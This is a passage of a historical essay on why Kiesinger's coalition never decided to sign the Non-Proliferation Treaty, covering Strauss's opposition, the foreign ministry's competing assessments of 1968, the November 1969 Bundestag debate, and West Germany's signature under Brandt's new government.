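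## Kiesinger's cabinet, 1967–1969: a decision that was never taken

Kiesinger's government could have passed almost any bill, and signing the treaty required only a cabinet decision. In February 1967 the ministers agreed to accept the treaty in principle and press for changes. Seeking those changes occupied the foreign ministry until the treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968. The cabinet then had to decide whether to sign, and it still had not decided when West Germans elected a new Bundestag almost fifteen months later, on 28 September 1969.

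The delay suited the treaty's opponents. Brandt's diplomats could not sign without the cabinet's approval, so West Germany would stay out of the treaty as long as the cabinet did not vote on it.

### Two letters to the chancellor

Strauss wrote to Kiesinger on 15 February 1967, two days before the cabinet's agreement in principle, in a letter marked "Personal!" that began "Dear Friend Kiesinger". Newspaper reports and telephone calls from members of the European Commission in Brussels had alarmed him. Strauss (1967), in *Letter, Minister Franz J. Strauß to Chancellor Kurt G. Kiesinger*, complained that Brandt had raised some misgivings in Washington, accepted reassuring explanations and then hinted that Germany would sign. He knew the argument that refusing would isolate the country. He had also heard that the United States might stop supplying enriched nuclear fuel, and he called this blackmail.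 In his view the treaty would reduce Germany to the "divided object of a super-cartel of the world powers", end the prospect of a politically united Europe and destroy what was left of the alliance spirit in NATO.

A passage about procedure mattered most for the next two and a half years. Strauss wrote that he would under no circumstances consent to a cabinet decision that ministers justified by saying they had no choice. He would fight it first inside the responsible bodies and then in public. The Wilson Center takes this to mean that accession was unthinkable as long as Strauss was a minister and the CSU belonged to the coalition. That is a fair reading, although Strauss did not mention resigning or bringing down the government. He also set no conditions. He described the matter as one of conscience rather than tactics, so nothing Brandt obtained from Washington could count towards his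 consent.

Brandt wrote his own letter to Kiesinger seventeen months later, on 15 July 1968. In it, he asked for the treaty to be signed in London, Moscow and Washington by early autumn (Brandt 1968, *Letter, Minister Willy Brandt to Chancellor Kurt G. Kiesinger*). Georg Ferdinand Duckwitz, a state secretary in the foreign ministry, had made similar arguments in a memorandum nine days earlier.

Brandt argued that West Germany would suffer more from hesitating than from signing, though he hardly praised the treaty itself. Other governments would regret hesitation by Brazil, India, Japan or Sweden without thinking less of them, but West German hesitation would revive the mistrust that still existed among the country's eastern neighbours and in some influential Western circles. He conceded that the signature itself might not matter much, but argued that every week of unnecessary delay did damage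 that a later signature could not undo.

Brandt then answered the arguments for waiting. One concerned the American interpretations, six statements in which the United States told its allies what the treaty did not forbid. Brandt replied that Bonn already knew them and that they were now public. Another concerned a conference of non-nuclear states due to open in Geneva at the end of August. He argued that most participants would have signed the treaty by then, and that West Germany would have an easier time there if it had signed too or could announce that it soon would. Some colleagues pointed to other countries that had doubts about the treaty. Brandt wrote that none of these countries would declare solidarity with Bonn or defend it.

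The most technical reason was Euratom. The European Commission saw no conflict between the treaty's aims and Euratom's, but it wanted member states to declare when signing that inspections would have to wait for a satisfactory agreement with the IAEA. Brandt saw no obstacle to signing on those terms and assumed that Italy and the Benelux countries would do so within weeks.

The newest objection was that the treaty's preamble refers to the United Nations Charter without reservation, while Moscow was still invoking the Charter's enemy-state clauses against West Germany. Brandt had publicly attacked Moscow's use of the clauses a few days earlier, but he had "the strongest concerns" about making it a reason not to sign. He thought this would give new importance to obsolete clauses and show massive mistrust of the United States.

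Brandt thought that waiting for the American presidential election in November 1968, as some people in Bonn wanted, would be a dangerous vote of no confidence in the sitting administration and most of the Senate. He also thought a longer delay would bring the treaty into West Germany's own election campaign and might break up the coalition. Signing at once would keep the treaty out of the campaign, and the government could finish reviewing it during ratification, after the West German election.

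So Brandt, too, was willing to leave the binding decision to the next Bundestag. He and the chancellor disagreed only about signing the treaty, which would still have left parliament free to reject it.

### The opponents inside Brandt's ministry

Strauss wanted a plain refusal. Several foreign ministry officials also wanted to keep West Germany out of the treaty but thought it unwise to ask for a yes or no. They preferred to discuss what a "good NPT" would look like, which the country might be able to join later. The Wilson Center traces this approach to an April 1967 letter by Alois Mertes, then a diplomat, and adds that its supporters implied that such a treaty was unachievable. Their critics, who called themselves "pragmatists and realists", called them "fundamentalists".

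Schnippenkötter and Grewe, the two ambassadors who had attacked the draft early in 1967, were both lawyers and among the most knowledgeable of the fundamentalists. Helmut Schmidt of the SPD had said openly in February 1967 that he would have dismissed Grewe. Brandt did not dismiss him, and Grewe remained ambassador to NATO until 1971.

Strauss had reason to dislike their method, even though it served his purpose. In the late summer of 1968 he told friends in the CSU that it had been a "big mistake" to allow Brandt and the foreign ministry to enter into "detailed negotiations", because the details obscured the core of the problem. Each improvement Bonn won in the text or the accompanying assurances made a later refusal harder to explain. One of Brandt's officials made much the same point in an internal note that September.

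In July 1968 the two kinds of opposition helped each other, probably without planning to. The day after the treaty opened for signature, Strauss sent Brandt a critical note that he said came from "French friends". According to the summary accompanying *Letter, Minister Franz J. Strauß to Federal Minister of Foreign Affairs*, the note warned that the wording on indirect transfer of control over nuclear weapons was ambiguous, and that Moscow might exploit it over the years to push Germany towards neutrality or to claim that stationing American weapons in non-nuclear countries broke the treaty. Brandt replied on 25 July by forwarding comments by Schnippenkötter, which attributed the ambiguity to "a quite conscious dissent" between the United States and the Soviet Union (*Letter, Minister Willy Brandt to Franz J. Strauß*, 1968).

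Brandt had presumably meant to settle the matter, but he had given Strauss the foreign ministry's written confirmation that the two superpowers interpreted the treaty differently. Strauss was editor-in-chief of the CSU's weekly *Bayernkurier*, which printed the whole paper on 15 February 1969. He was still citing it that November.

The loose group that favoured signing included Brandt, Duckwitz and a slowly growing number of officials who disliked the treaty but thought that staying out would be too damaging for West Germany. The ministry's policy planning staff under Egon Bahr pushed yet another assessment, aggressively so according to the Wilson Center. Bahr was not a career diplomat, but he had been Brandt's confidant since Brandt was mayor of West Berlin, and this gave his staff more influence than its rank in the ministry suggested.

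Some diplomats simply advised caution. In the spring of 1968 it was still unclear how many countries would back the treaty in the United Nations. In *Aufzeichnung des Ministerialdirektors Ruete* (1968), Hans Ruete, who headed the ministry department responsible for the treaty, reported on a survey of non-nuclear states that belonged neither to the two military alliances nor to the Geneva disarmament conference. He counted 36 governments likely to vote in favour, 34 that would not commit themselves and two against, Gabon and Guinea. He recommended that Brandt stay away from the debate in New York, because the communist states would portray his presence as a German attempt to wreck the treaty, and Brandt did not go.

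On the same day Sigismund von Braun, the West German observer at the United Nations, advised Bonn not to sign yet. In a telegram printed alongside Ruete's paper, Braun wrote that the government's attitude to the treaty had earned it a certain respect in New York, where people saw West Germany beginning to develop its own national profile. He wanted Bonn first to clarify the American interpretations and guarantees, though he thought this would be impossible before the American election, and to make the treaty part of a wider security arrangement for Europe.

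Braun's assessment contradicts what Brandt told Kiesinger three months later about the damage that hesitation was doing. Braun was well placed to hear what other delegations thought, but he was writing in April, before any state had signed. On 13 June, the day after the General Assembly endorsed the treaty, Schnippenkötter still predicted that many governments would take their time. Schnippenkötter (1968), in *Schnippenkötter an Auswärtiges Amt*, wrote that not even all the co-sponsors of the resolution could be expected to hurry. About fifty states besides the three sponsoring powers signed on 1 July, including East Germany. Italy, Japan, Sweden and India did not, so West Germany was not alone in holding back, but other governments could now compare it with East Germany.

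### Strauss threatens to split the CDU/CSU

In the late-summer conversation in which he criticised the negotiations, Strauss also said he was determined to end the joint CDU/CSU parliamentary group if the government was prepared to sign. The Wilson Center takes this from a handwritten note of 16 September 1968 by Karl Theodor zu Guttenberg, a CSU deputy and parliamentary state secretary in Kiesinger's chancellery. The note records a remark among party friends, not an ultimatum to the chancellor. Even so, Guttenberg knew of the threat while working for Kiesinger, and Kiesinger had had Strauss's letter since February 1967.

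The government could do without the CSU's votes, but the threat was dangerous to Kiesinger because it could weaken the CDU. The two Christian parties had won 245 voting seats at the 1965 election and the SPD 202, but the CDU alone had 196. If the CSU left the joint group, the SPD would become the largest group in the Bundestag, and Kiesinger would be a chancellor from the smaller of the two main coalition parties. A separate CSU could also run candidates outside Bavaria and compete with the CDU for conservative voters at the next election.

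A formal refusal was also risky, because the SPD and the FDP together held 251 seats, just enough to elect a chancellor without either Christian party. But Brandt did not threaten to do this. In his July letter he wrote that the coalition should avoid breaking up while it still had important work to do. It was therefore safer for Kiesinger to disappoint Brandt, who had made clear that he wanted the government to last, than to disappoint the partner who said he would break with the CDU over a signature.

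On whether Strauss would have carried out the threat, the Wilson Center points to late 1976, when he persuaded the CSU's deputies to end the joint group so that the party could compete throughout West Germany. The CDU answered that it could stand for election in Bavaria, and the CSU reversed its decision. This suggests that a split would have hurt the CSU as well and that a determined CDU leader could have resisted. But Kiesinger would have had to take that risk a year before a general election, for a treaty he did not like.

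### The cost of not signing

On the night of 20 August 1968, Soviet troops and their allies invaded Czechoslovakia and ended the Prague Spring. The Australian Embassy in Bonn (1968) reported nine days later that the crisis had made Germans, from the chancellor down, more anxious about their security and more interested in strengthening NATO. According to the cable, they considered it vital that the treaty not impair Euratom, not hinder the peaceful use of atomic energy, and leave a united Europe able to have atomic weapons. The cable described the treaty as "a shaky instrument" even with the American interpretations.

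Kiesinger now asked the foreign ministry to examine what the political consequences would be if West Germany did not sign. He did not ask about the drawbacks or benefits of signing. On 30 August Ruete forwarded the question to Grewe at NATO, to Schnippenkötter, who was attending the conference of non-nuclear states in Geneva, and to Helmut Allardt, the ambassador in Moscow.

Grewe's telegram of 5 September, *Consequences of a potential German non-signing of the NP Treaty* (1968), was the boldest of the answers. It considered only the effects on NATO and distinguished two cases. In the first, West Germany's refusal to sign would cause the treaty to fail. Grewe thought this possible because Moscow had repeatedly said that it was interested only in a treaty that West Germany signed, and countries such as Sweden had called the German signature essential to their own position. He thought the treaty's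 failure would benefit NATO and was probably necessary for its survival, because he considered the alliance and the treaty incompatible in the long run. He argued that Washington had negotiated with the potential enemy an agreement directed against its own allies, and that this would undermine the alliance politically and morally.

Bonn would face a "severe stress test" if it caused the treaty to fail. Grewe believed it could survive this within the alliance if it chose its moment well, and he thought the disillusionment after the invasion of Czechoslovakia offered such a moment. In his view, Bonn should point out that it had already renounced nuclear weapons in 1954 and that the treaty gave Moscow pretexts to interfere in German affairs.

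In his second case, the treaty entered into force without West Germany. His argument here is much weaker, and he seems to have known it. The United States would keep its nuclear policy within the treaty's limits whatever Bonn did, so most of the harm he expected for NATO would happen anyway. Other countries would press Bonn for years, and staying out might become too damaging, in which case the government could reconsider.

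Grewe concluded that there was no compelling reason to sign soon. He hoped that Republican senators would not limit their presidential candidate's options by ratifying quickly, and added that "maybe one can also contribute towards it". The ambassador was thus suggesting that Bonn might help slow ratification in Washington, although his minister had asked for signature by early autumn.

In July, Brandt had hoped to arrive at the Geneva conference as the representative of a state that had signed the treaty or was about to. In Brandt (1968), *Speech at the Conference of non-nuclear nations in Geneva, 3 September 1968*, he stressed that West Germany refused to make or own nuclear weapons and sought no control over those stored on its soil, but he did not announce that it would sign.

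Schnippenkötter used this speech as evidence for delay. In *Report No. 597 from Swidbert Schnippenkötter, Geneva* (Schnippenkötter, 1968), his reply sent late on 6 September, he observed that delegates had received the minister well although he had neither announced nor implied accession. Schnippenkötter defined not signing primarily as leaving the question open. He expected the objective consequences to be small and the effect on the atmosphere to be greater. He thought some Democrats in the United States would be irritated. The Soviet Union would increase its propaganda, he predicted, but could do nothing practical against Berlin or West German security and would still negotiate with Washington about limiting nuclear arms. He expected the strongest emotional reaction in the Benelux countries, Scandinavia and Canada.

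Schnippenkötter attached conditions to these estimates. Bonn had to make clear that it would remain non-nuclear, for instance by keeping its 1954 promise, staying in Euratom and taking part in an inspection agreement with the IAEA even without signing the treaty. Other countries also had to understand its reasons. He remarked that citing the Soviet claim to a right of intervention would win more sympathy than the reasons given by the Deutsches Atomforum, the nuclear industry's association, "not to mention the question of the latter's veracity". Although he was one of the treaty's ablest critics in the government, he evidently did not quite believe the industry complaints that had filled the newspapers in 1967.

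He advised the government, as a tactic, not to name a date for its decision, because it would have to excuse itself if it missed one. It should speak only of factual issues that still needed work, and decide on accession only once it had resolved them.

On 7 September, Allardt sent a proposal for a compromise. According to the Wilson Center, he recommended signing in Washington and London under certain conditions, and signing in Moscow only if the Soviet Union was accommodating. This would have satisfied West Germany's allies without rewarding the Soviet Union for the invasion. But Brandt had argued for signing in all three capitals, partly to deprive Moscow of a propaganda weapon, and withholding the Moscow signature would have left the Soviets with that weapon.

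Ruete also asked for an assessment from inside the ministry, which he assigned to Otto Hauber, a disarmament specialist in Schnippenkötter's own subdivision. Hauber consulted several other sections and borrowed some of his superior's points on Euratom and nuclear trade, but disagreed with him on the politics.

Hauber (1968), in *Note requested by the Federal Chancellor regarding the consequences*, assumed that the treaty would enter into force and that the other four non-nuclear Euratom members would join, along with nearly all of NATO and advanced industrial countries such as Japan and Sweden. In that case, West Germany would isolate itself by staying out. It would strain relations with the United States, on whose protection it depended, and strengthen those in the alliance who saw NATO partly as a way of taming Germany. Hauber expected a President Nixon to continue the policy of non-proliferation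 because it served American interests.

Hauber acknowledged that outside the treaty West Germany could in theory take part in joint nuclear projects with other non-members. He thought that in practice it would lose room for manoeuvre, because its allies would enforce the old restrictions on production extremely strictly. France, the most obvious partner, had refused the treaty but was unavailable because it opposed any improvement in West Germany's nuclear status.

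The Soviet Union might react more harshly than Schnippenkötter supposed. It could try to revive the four-power arrangements of 1945 for controlling Germany. It could also make its own ratification depend on West Germany's and then blame Bonn if the treaty failed.

Hauber was more cautious about nuclear trade. Suppliers would demand IAEA safeguards on the fuel that West German reactors needed, but Bonn might meet this demand by joining the Euratom inspection agreement and not the treaty. It might even gain a small advantage, since it would be free of the treaty's export rules when it sold equipment to other countries outside the treaty. He worried more about Euratom. If West Germany stayed out, the Netherlands might try to make its own agreement with the IAEA, and the other members would accuse Bonn of destroying the common nuclear market.

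He also thought that nobody would accept an indefinite delay for long. Once the Czechoslovak crisis calmed down and countries such as Italy, Switzerland and Japan had decided, other governments would treat Bonn's unresolved factual issues as a pretext. They also would not understand a refusal after the treaty's sponsors had adopted many West German proposals.

### No common denominator

Hauber told Ruete on 16 September that the positions "cannot be reduced to a common denominator". Ruete had both Schnippenkötter's draft and Hauber's sent to Brandt that same day. The two papers came from the same part of the ministry but gave opposite answers, and Brandt had to use them to prepare for his conversation with Kiesinger.

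Much of the disagreement came from different assumptions. Schnippenkötter conceded that the consequences would be larger if the rest of the world accepted the treaty and West Germany did not, but he set this case aside as unrealistic policy. Hauber's whole paper was about that case. The two were close when they considered the same situation, and Hauber agreed that West Germany had no severe harm to fear if the treaty collapsed for reasons unrelated to Bonn. Grewe and Hauber both expected years of pressure if the treaty entered into force. Grewe wanted to find out whether the country could bear it, and Hauber thought it probably could not.

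The quarrel was partly over whether a Republican victory in the American election would make a difference. Grewe and Schnippenkötter had placed some of their hopes in one. Richard Nixon won in November 1968, but his victory made little difference, as Hauber had predicted, and the Senate approved the treaty on 13 March 1969 by 83 votes to 15.

More information about Nixon or the Swedes would not have resolved the rest of the disagreement between Grewe and Hauber. Grewe believed the treaty was bad for NATO and that West Germany should be ready to let it fail. Hauber was asking how a country that depended on its allies could avoid quarrelling with them.

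The exercise gave Kiesinger a respectable argument for waiting. Bonn could sign later, and Grewe based his advice on that option. If the treaty failed, there would be nothing to sign, and if it succeeded, the government could reconsider. Brandt and Hauber replied that the longer Bonn waited, the more it stood to lose. Neither view was fully tested, because Brandt's new government signed three months before the treaty entered into force.

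### Losing votes to the NPD

The NPD had kept growing since its first successes in 1966. In April 1968 it won 9.8 per cent in Baden-Württemberg, the state that Kiesinger had governed before he became chancellor. According to Schrafstetter, both Christian parties worried that signing before the 1969 election would drive many of their voters to the far right. Kiesinger raised the problem with John McCloy, President Johnson's envoy, and with Harold Wilson, the British prime minister. Wilson was not very worried and said that the NPD reminded him of the Welsh nationalists. He still wanted West Germany to sign.

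The NPD's rise was also an argument for signing. Schrafstetter quotes a warning in a government analysis that NPD gains combined with abstention from the treaty "could lead to complete international isolation". Braun had listed the NPD's gains among West Germany's liabilities at the United Nations. Hauber feared the conclusions foreigners would draw if West Germany refused to sign while the NPD was growing and the time limit on prosecuting Nazi crimes was approaching. Even Grewe said the "NPD problem" might make staying out too damaging.

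Brandt also wanted to sign well before the campaign, so that voters would have a year to lose interest. He thought that if the government hesitated and then signed under pressure, nationalists would accuse both coalition parties of subservience and betrayal.

His plan might have worked, but the risk would have fallen mainly on the CDU and CSU, which were competing with the NPD for the same voters. Their fear was reasonable, since a small shift of votes on the right could matter a good deal in a close election. In September 1969 the NPD won 4.3 per cent, just short of the five per cent it needed to enter the Bundestag, and the CDU/CSU ended seven seats short of a majority.

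It is much less certain that the treaty would have caused such a movement. Even after the press campaign of early 1967, few West Germans told Allensbach they were flatly against signing. Kiesinger may also have found it convenient to cite the NPD to foreign visitors, since he could then explain the delay without criticising a treaty their governments had sponsored.

### Waiting for the election

The argument continued through the winter and spring, largely in the same terms. Early in 1969 the government was seeking an assurance from Moscow that signing would have the same consequences for West Germany as for any other non-nuclear state. This again raised the enemy-state question, which Brandt had not wanted to make a condition.

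Deputies of both governing parties were still asking for explanations. The SPD group had set up a working party on non-proliferation, and on 3 March Duckwitz sent it the foreign ministry's answers to a list of questions, including whether inspections would harm industry. *Aufzeichnung des Ministerialdirektors Ruete* (Ruete, 1969) contains the answer in a note, which was that everything would depend on the agreement between Euratom and the IAEA. The non-nuclear Euratom members had therefore agreed not to ratify before that agreement existed and to say so when they signed.

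This was a strong reply to the industrial objection, because West Germany could sign without accepting any inspections until it knew the terms. But in its answers to both parliamentary groups, the foreign ministry had also reassured deputies with an American promise that was already failing. In a secret paper of 13 November 1967, the United States had said that before ratifying the treaty it would have to take account of how far the talks between Euratom and the IAEA had progressed. On 18 March 1969, five days after the Senate vote, the State Department explained that it had made this promise assuming the talks would be under way by then. They were not, so the promise had no effect.

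Ruete noted that the Americans had never mentioned any such limitation in the detailed consultations. He advised against insisting on the promise, because Nixon's administration was generally more understanding than its predecessor and Bonn should not irritate it. Bonn should instead ask Washington to press the Netherlands and Belgium to move faster on the inspection agreement. Another state secretary, Günther Harkort, passed the matter to Brandt and warned him that it might cause trouble at home. The point was minor, but in this case the treaty's opponents were right in their constant claim that American assurances would not last.

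The Wilson Center attributes the coalition's survival to Kiesinger's readiness to postpone the basic decision and to the approaching end of the parliamentary term. By the spring of 1969 he had little reason to stop postponing it, because a cabinet vote might have destroyed the government a few months before an election that would change the balance of power anyway. He had had more of a choice the previous autumn, but he did not take up Brandt's proposal to sign the treaty a year before the election and leave the binding decision until afterward.

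### How far the reluctance went

The American remark of November 1967 that not one of the fifty or sixty top people in Bonn supported the treaty seems to make Strauss almost irrelevant, merely the loudest of many opponents. Considerable evidence supports this. Grewe and Schnippenkötter formed their views independently of the CSU, and Braun advised delay for diplomatic reasons of his own. In his letter to Kiesinger, Brandt warned of the dangers of hesitation but said little in favour of the treaty itself.

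But the remark is about what people liked, and it dates from November 1967, when the American and Soviet negotiators had not yet agreed on an inspection article and no one in Bonn had a final text to accept or reject. By the following July the foreign minister and his state secretary were both urging signature, and by September so was a specialist in the disarmament section. They may well have disliked the treaty as much as before, but they had concluded that West Germany should sign it anyway, and a count of the treaty's supporters would not include them.

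Most of the doubts these people shared were also ones a government could express while signing. It could declare how it understood the treaty and postpone ratification until it was satisfied about inspections. The European Commission had recommended roughly this for Euratom's members. But no declaration could meet Strauss's objection, and he alone backed his objection with a threat that could make the chancellor's party lose its position in the Bundestag.

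Strauss did not necessarily prevent Kiesinger from doing something he wanted to do. Neither the letters nor the assessments of September 1968 show any sign that the chancellor was eager to sign. He had asked only about the consequences of refusing, and he had earlier found loud opposition at home useful in his dealings with Washington. The CSU's threat gave him a reason to avoid a decision that he would probably have been glad to avoid anyway. It is impossible to say how he would have acted if Strauss had been willing to give way, because Kiesinger never tested whether Strauss would.

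The change of government in October 1969 shows that the wider reluctance about the treaty was not enough by itself to prevent signature. Grewe was still at NATO, the foreign ministry still had its sceptics, and the text of the treaty had not changed. But with the CDU and CSU out of the cabinet, West Germany signed about five weeks after Brandt became chancellor.

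## November 1969: the CDU/CSU in opposition tries to stop the signature

In late October 1969 the treaty's opponents lost their seats in the cabinet, and Brandt's SPD-FDP coalition could decide to sign without them. Strauss's threat to break up the joint parliamentary group had also lost its force, because a split between the CDU and the CSU would now have hurt only the opposition.

The CDU/CSU could still make the government explain itself. Its "major interpellation" (*Große Anfrage*) on the treaty was the first printed paper of the new Bundestag, VI/1. In this procedure, a parliamentary group submits written questions on an important subject to the government. The government must reply in writing and the Bundestag debates the reply, but ministers do not have to change their policy.

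Gerhard Stoltenberg, the former science minister, said the group had acted because leading Social Democrats were promising an early signature even before Brandt had been elected chancellor. Helmut Schmidt had done so on 2 October at the British Labour Party's conference. The group's questions and the government's written answer of 7 November (printed paper VI/50) appear, from the speeches, to have dealt with civil nuclear energy, disarmament, the value of the American interpretations and what would happen if NATO dissolved. The group also asked how universal the treaty could be if West Germany stayed out.

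The debate took place on Wednesday 12 November, according to the Bundestag's stenographic record, *10. Sitzung* (1969). The Wilson Center dates it to 8 November, which was a Saturday.

### What the opposition wanted settled first

Stoltenberg opened with a speech much milder than the campaign of 1967. He supported the aim of preventing new national nuclear forces and acknowledged that the text had improved, which he credited largely to his own party's criticism in the winter of 1966–67. He wanted the government to keep its decision open until the end of the negotiations, rather than reject the treaty for good, and to make it credible that West Germany would join if it obtained precisely defined conditions.

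His main condition concerned inspections. The treaty allowed Euratom to negotiate jointly with the IAEA but did not guarantee that the IAEA would only verify Euratom's findings. Euratom's members had not even agreed on a detailed position. It was also unclear who would pay for the rapidly growing number of inspections if some members of the IAEA rejected the treaty and others did not have to accept inspections. Researchers in Karlsruhe had developed instruments to track the flow of nuclear material through reactors, which would reduce the need for inspectors to enter the plants. Stoltenberg warned that this method would be harder to use in factories that made or reprocessed fuel.

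He saw no reason to hurry. The treaty was not yet in force, and China, France, India, Japan, Brazil, Israel and Switzerland were among the states that had not signed. He asked Brandt to seek a common position on inspections at the coming European summit in The Hague.

Kurt Birrenbach, the group's second main speaker, spoke on security and made further requests. He wanted the government to wait until the Soviet Union had ratified the treaty, because only then could Bonn be sure that Moscow had ratified without contradicting the American interpretations. He wanted Washington to renew its October 1968 promise to defend West Germany until reunification. He also asked for a formal reservation, to be confirmed by the United States and the European partners, protecting the European option, including purely defensive nuclear weapons.

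Birrenbach's most ambitious demand was that Moscow accept Article 2 of the United Nations Charter, which bans the threat or use of force, as the basis of its entire relationship with West Germany. This would have ended the Soviet claim to a right to intervene under the Charter's enemy-state clauses. He reasoned that Moscow wanted the German signature more than anything else in the treaty, so Bonn should ask for this concession before it signed.

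Georg Kliesing, another CDU deputy, wanted the nuclear powers to make a concrete commitment to disarm. He recalled that Lord Chalfont, Britain's disarmament minister, had said in 1966 that it would be foolish to expect other countries to renounce nuclear weapons unless nuclear disarmament had begun. Article VI now required only negotiations in good faith, and each nuclear power would judge its own good faith. Brandt had called the treaty a practical lever for disarmament, but Kliesing replied that Bonn's lever was its signature, which it was about to give up without getting anything in return.

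### Whether a signature would weaken Bonn's position

Brandt, Stoltenberg and Walter Scheel, the new FDP foreign minister, all wanted a satisfactory inspection agreement before the treaty bound West Germany. They disagreed about whether Bonn should sign before it had one.

Stoltenberg argued that signing first would weaken West Germany's bargaining position. He also thought signing first was improper, because a government should sign only when it knew the full consequences and intended to bring about ratification.

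The coalition replied that Euratom could not settle the matter until West Germany had signed. The European Commission needed a mandate from the five non-nuclear member states before it could negotiate with the agency, and the other four, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, had already signed. Gerhard Flämig of the SPD compared the opposition's position to a snake biting its own tail, because it wanted an agreement before signature, while the Commission could not start negotiating without evidence that all five intended to join. Scheel also wondered why a parliament should care more about the government's right to sign than about its own right to decide on ratification.

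The coalition had the stronger argument on inspections, because Bonn could still refuse to ratify and did hold back until Euratom and the agency had concluded their agreement in 1973. But Scheel had overstated his case, as Stoltenberg showed. Scheel had told the Bundestag that the unhindered civil use of nuclear energy was assured, then said that the inspection problems would be solved before ratification. Stoltenberg replied that those unsolved problems could lead to discrimination.

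Kliesing's argument about disarmament was weaker, because West Germany could have signed and still kept much of the same leverage by withholding ratification. One non-nuclear state also seems unlikely to have won a disarmament commitment from the superpowers after more than ninety governments had signed a text without one. Brandt had some hope for the American-Soviet talks on strategic arms, due to open in Helsinki on 17 November. Kliesing said the two powers were holding them out of self-interest, which was probably true but did not make the talks less useful.

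Birrenbach's case was harder to answer, because Moscow would have less reason to make concessions once West Germany had signed. Fritz-Rudolf Schultz of the FDP asked why Birrenbach wanted to bargain with the Soviet Union at all if he thought it so irreconcilable, but a hostile government may still make concessions to get something it wants. Brandt replied more convincingly that Bonn should deal with the enemy-state clauses in separate talks with Moscow on renouncing force, which his government was about to begin. West Germany relied on the Western alliance for its security.

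Waiting for Soviet ratification risked deadlock. Bußmann, an SPD deputy giving his first speech, said there was a suspicion that Moscow might refuse to ratify because Bonn had not committed itself, and then blame Bonn for the treaty's failure.

Scheel and Hans Leussink, the independent science minister, warned that staying out of the treaty would do damage. Leussink feared for the common nuclear market, which would have to accommodate France as a nuclear power, four treaty members, and West Germany as a non-member subject to the treaty's export rules. He reported that he had met leading representatives of the nuclear industry the previous Saturday and that none of them thought staying out was conceivable. Flämig calculated that a one-day interruption in the fuel supply would cost an ordinary electricity company 300,000 marks.

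The coalition was less careful about the 1954 renunciation, which Schultz and Brandt both described incorrectly. Rainer Barzel, the chairman of the CDU/CSU group, pointed out that West Germany had made that promise only to its Western allies. Schultz replied that he had always thought it applied to everyone. Brandt told deputies that it covered the use of nuclear weapons as well as their production.

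### The record of the previous government

The CDU/CSU had been in office only weeks earlier, and the coalition knew what CDU/CSU ministers and deputies had said then. Scheel cited a remark that Stoltenberg had made in Vienna on 14 May about a possible signature at the end of the year. After the lunch break, Stoltenberg replied that he had made the remark in a confidential official conversation with the head of the IAEA. He said he had told him that Bonn could decide once it had settled all the open points, perhaps by the end of the year and perhaps later. He warned that if ministers went on quoting such conversations, former ministers would no longer keep quiet about what they knew from the cabinet.

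Brandt then began to quote a letter that Birrenbach had sent to Kiesinger on 16 June. When the opposition protested, he summarised it instead, saying that Birrenbach had accepted that Bonn could settle many questions only after signing. Barzel fetched a copy from his group's archive and read out more of it. The letter did contain that concession, but Birrenbach had also rejected Brandt's proposals as a whole and insisted on negotiating certain points with Washington and Moscow before signing.

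Both men had quoted the letter fairly, and it shows that the opposition had not invented its conditions after losing power. But Kiesinger's cabinet had not adopted all of them. On 13 August 1969 it had listed the matters that still needed clarification and instructed the foreign ministry to negotiate with Washington. According to Brandt, the list included almost everything Birrenbach wanted except a settlement of the enemy-state clauses as part of the treaty talks. Barzel's parliamentary group may always have wanted to clarify relations with the Soviet Union first, as he maintained, but by Brandt's account Kiesinger had not made settling the clauses in those talks a condition.

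The August list also gives reason to doubt that further delay was needed. The talks with Washington lasted from 29 to 31 October, and Scheel called the result good. Brandt remarked that the previous government could have cleared up these points somewhat earlier if it had wanted to. Three days is a short time to settle matters that had supposedly stood in the way of a decision, although Washington may have been more helpful to a government that was clearly about to sign.

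### Opponents of the treaty and supporters of delay

Brandt said that nobody had yet spoken in favour of refusing the treaty, and concluded that the dispute was about when to sign, not whether to sign. Barzel called out that it was about how. Karl Theodor zu Guttenberg of the CSU, who spoke after them, also rejected Brandt's description and said his friends wanted concrete answers on concrete points.

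The speakers nevertheless wanted different things. A government could meet Stoltenberg's conditions, since Euratom and the agency could agree on inspections and costs. Barzel wanted the committees to establish exactly what the ban on indirect control of nuclear weapons meant. Washington could also grant some of Birrenbach's requests. But no West German government could make the Soviet Union give up its claims, and Kliesing's demand for concrete disarmament commitments would have required a new bargain between the superpowers. A deputy who insisted on all of these conditions was in practice asking West Germany to stay out of the treaty.

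Guttenberg came closer to opposing the treaty itself. He welcomed it as an obstacle to the spread of nuclear weapons, but he doubted its methods and thought it would make non-nuclear Europeans more dependent on the United States. He answered the coalition's warning about isolation by saying that if West Germany had to sign for fear of being isolated, the proposal was already a bad one because it restricted the country's freedom of action.

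In the chamber the opposition asked for clarification, but the criticism outside was harsher. Strauss, who was absent on convalescent leave, attacked the treaty in an article for the CSU's *Bayernkurier*, dismissing the new interpretations as a fig leaf for a decision the government had already taken. Schultz quoted a news agency report on the article. Flämig read out a still harsher passage from a newspaper close to the CSU, which compared Brandt to Gustav Bauer, the Social Democrat who headed the government when Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles.

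Other CDU deputies seemed more willing to join the treaty. Joachim Raffert of the SPD said that a few days earlier, CDU members at the Inter-Parliamentary Union meeting in New Delhi had voted for a resolution urging governments to sign and ratify it. They could have abstained, as eighteen delegates did. Birrenbach answered that he was speaking for the parliamentary group and that the vote was irrelevant. Barzel said he would have voted the same way, because one could support non-proliferation in general and still find that the conditions for West Germany were not yet right.

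This vagueness suited the group because a demand for further clarification could unite deputies who expected to accept the treaty eventually with those who hoped the clarification would never end. Kiesinger had held his cabinet together in much the same way, but the opposition could not postpone the decision as he had.

### Why the opposition could not prevent the signature

Scheel reminded the Bundestag that signing was a matter for the government alone. The contents list of the parliamentary record shows no motion under the interpellation, and the coalition's majority could have voted one down.

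The opposition obtained one concession, which depended on the government's goodwill. Barzel reminded Brandt of an understanding that he would wait to sign until the Bundestag and its committees had finished with the matter. This gave deputies time to ask about the meaning of "control", on which the Americans and the Soviets had left a possible disagreement unresolved. Brandt explained that, at Washington's request, the government would discuss the details only behind closed doors.

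The foreign affairs and defence committees held their confidential joint session on 27 November, according to the Wilson Center. The government signed the treaty the next day, which left deputies no time to turn anything they had learned into new demands on Washington or Moscow. Brandt also did not wait for the summit in The Hague, which opened on 1 December.

### The note and declaration of 28 November

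West German diplomats signed the treaty in Washington, London and Moscow and handed over a note and a nineteen-point declaration. Both texts are in *Vorbehalte der Bundesregierung bei Unterzeichnung des NPT 1975*, a page published by IALANA, an association of lawyers against nuclear weapons. The page also contains the shorter declaration West Germany made when it ratified the treaty in 1975.

The government went furthest on inspections. It declared that it would not ratify until Euratom and the IAEA had reached an agreement that met four requirements:

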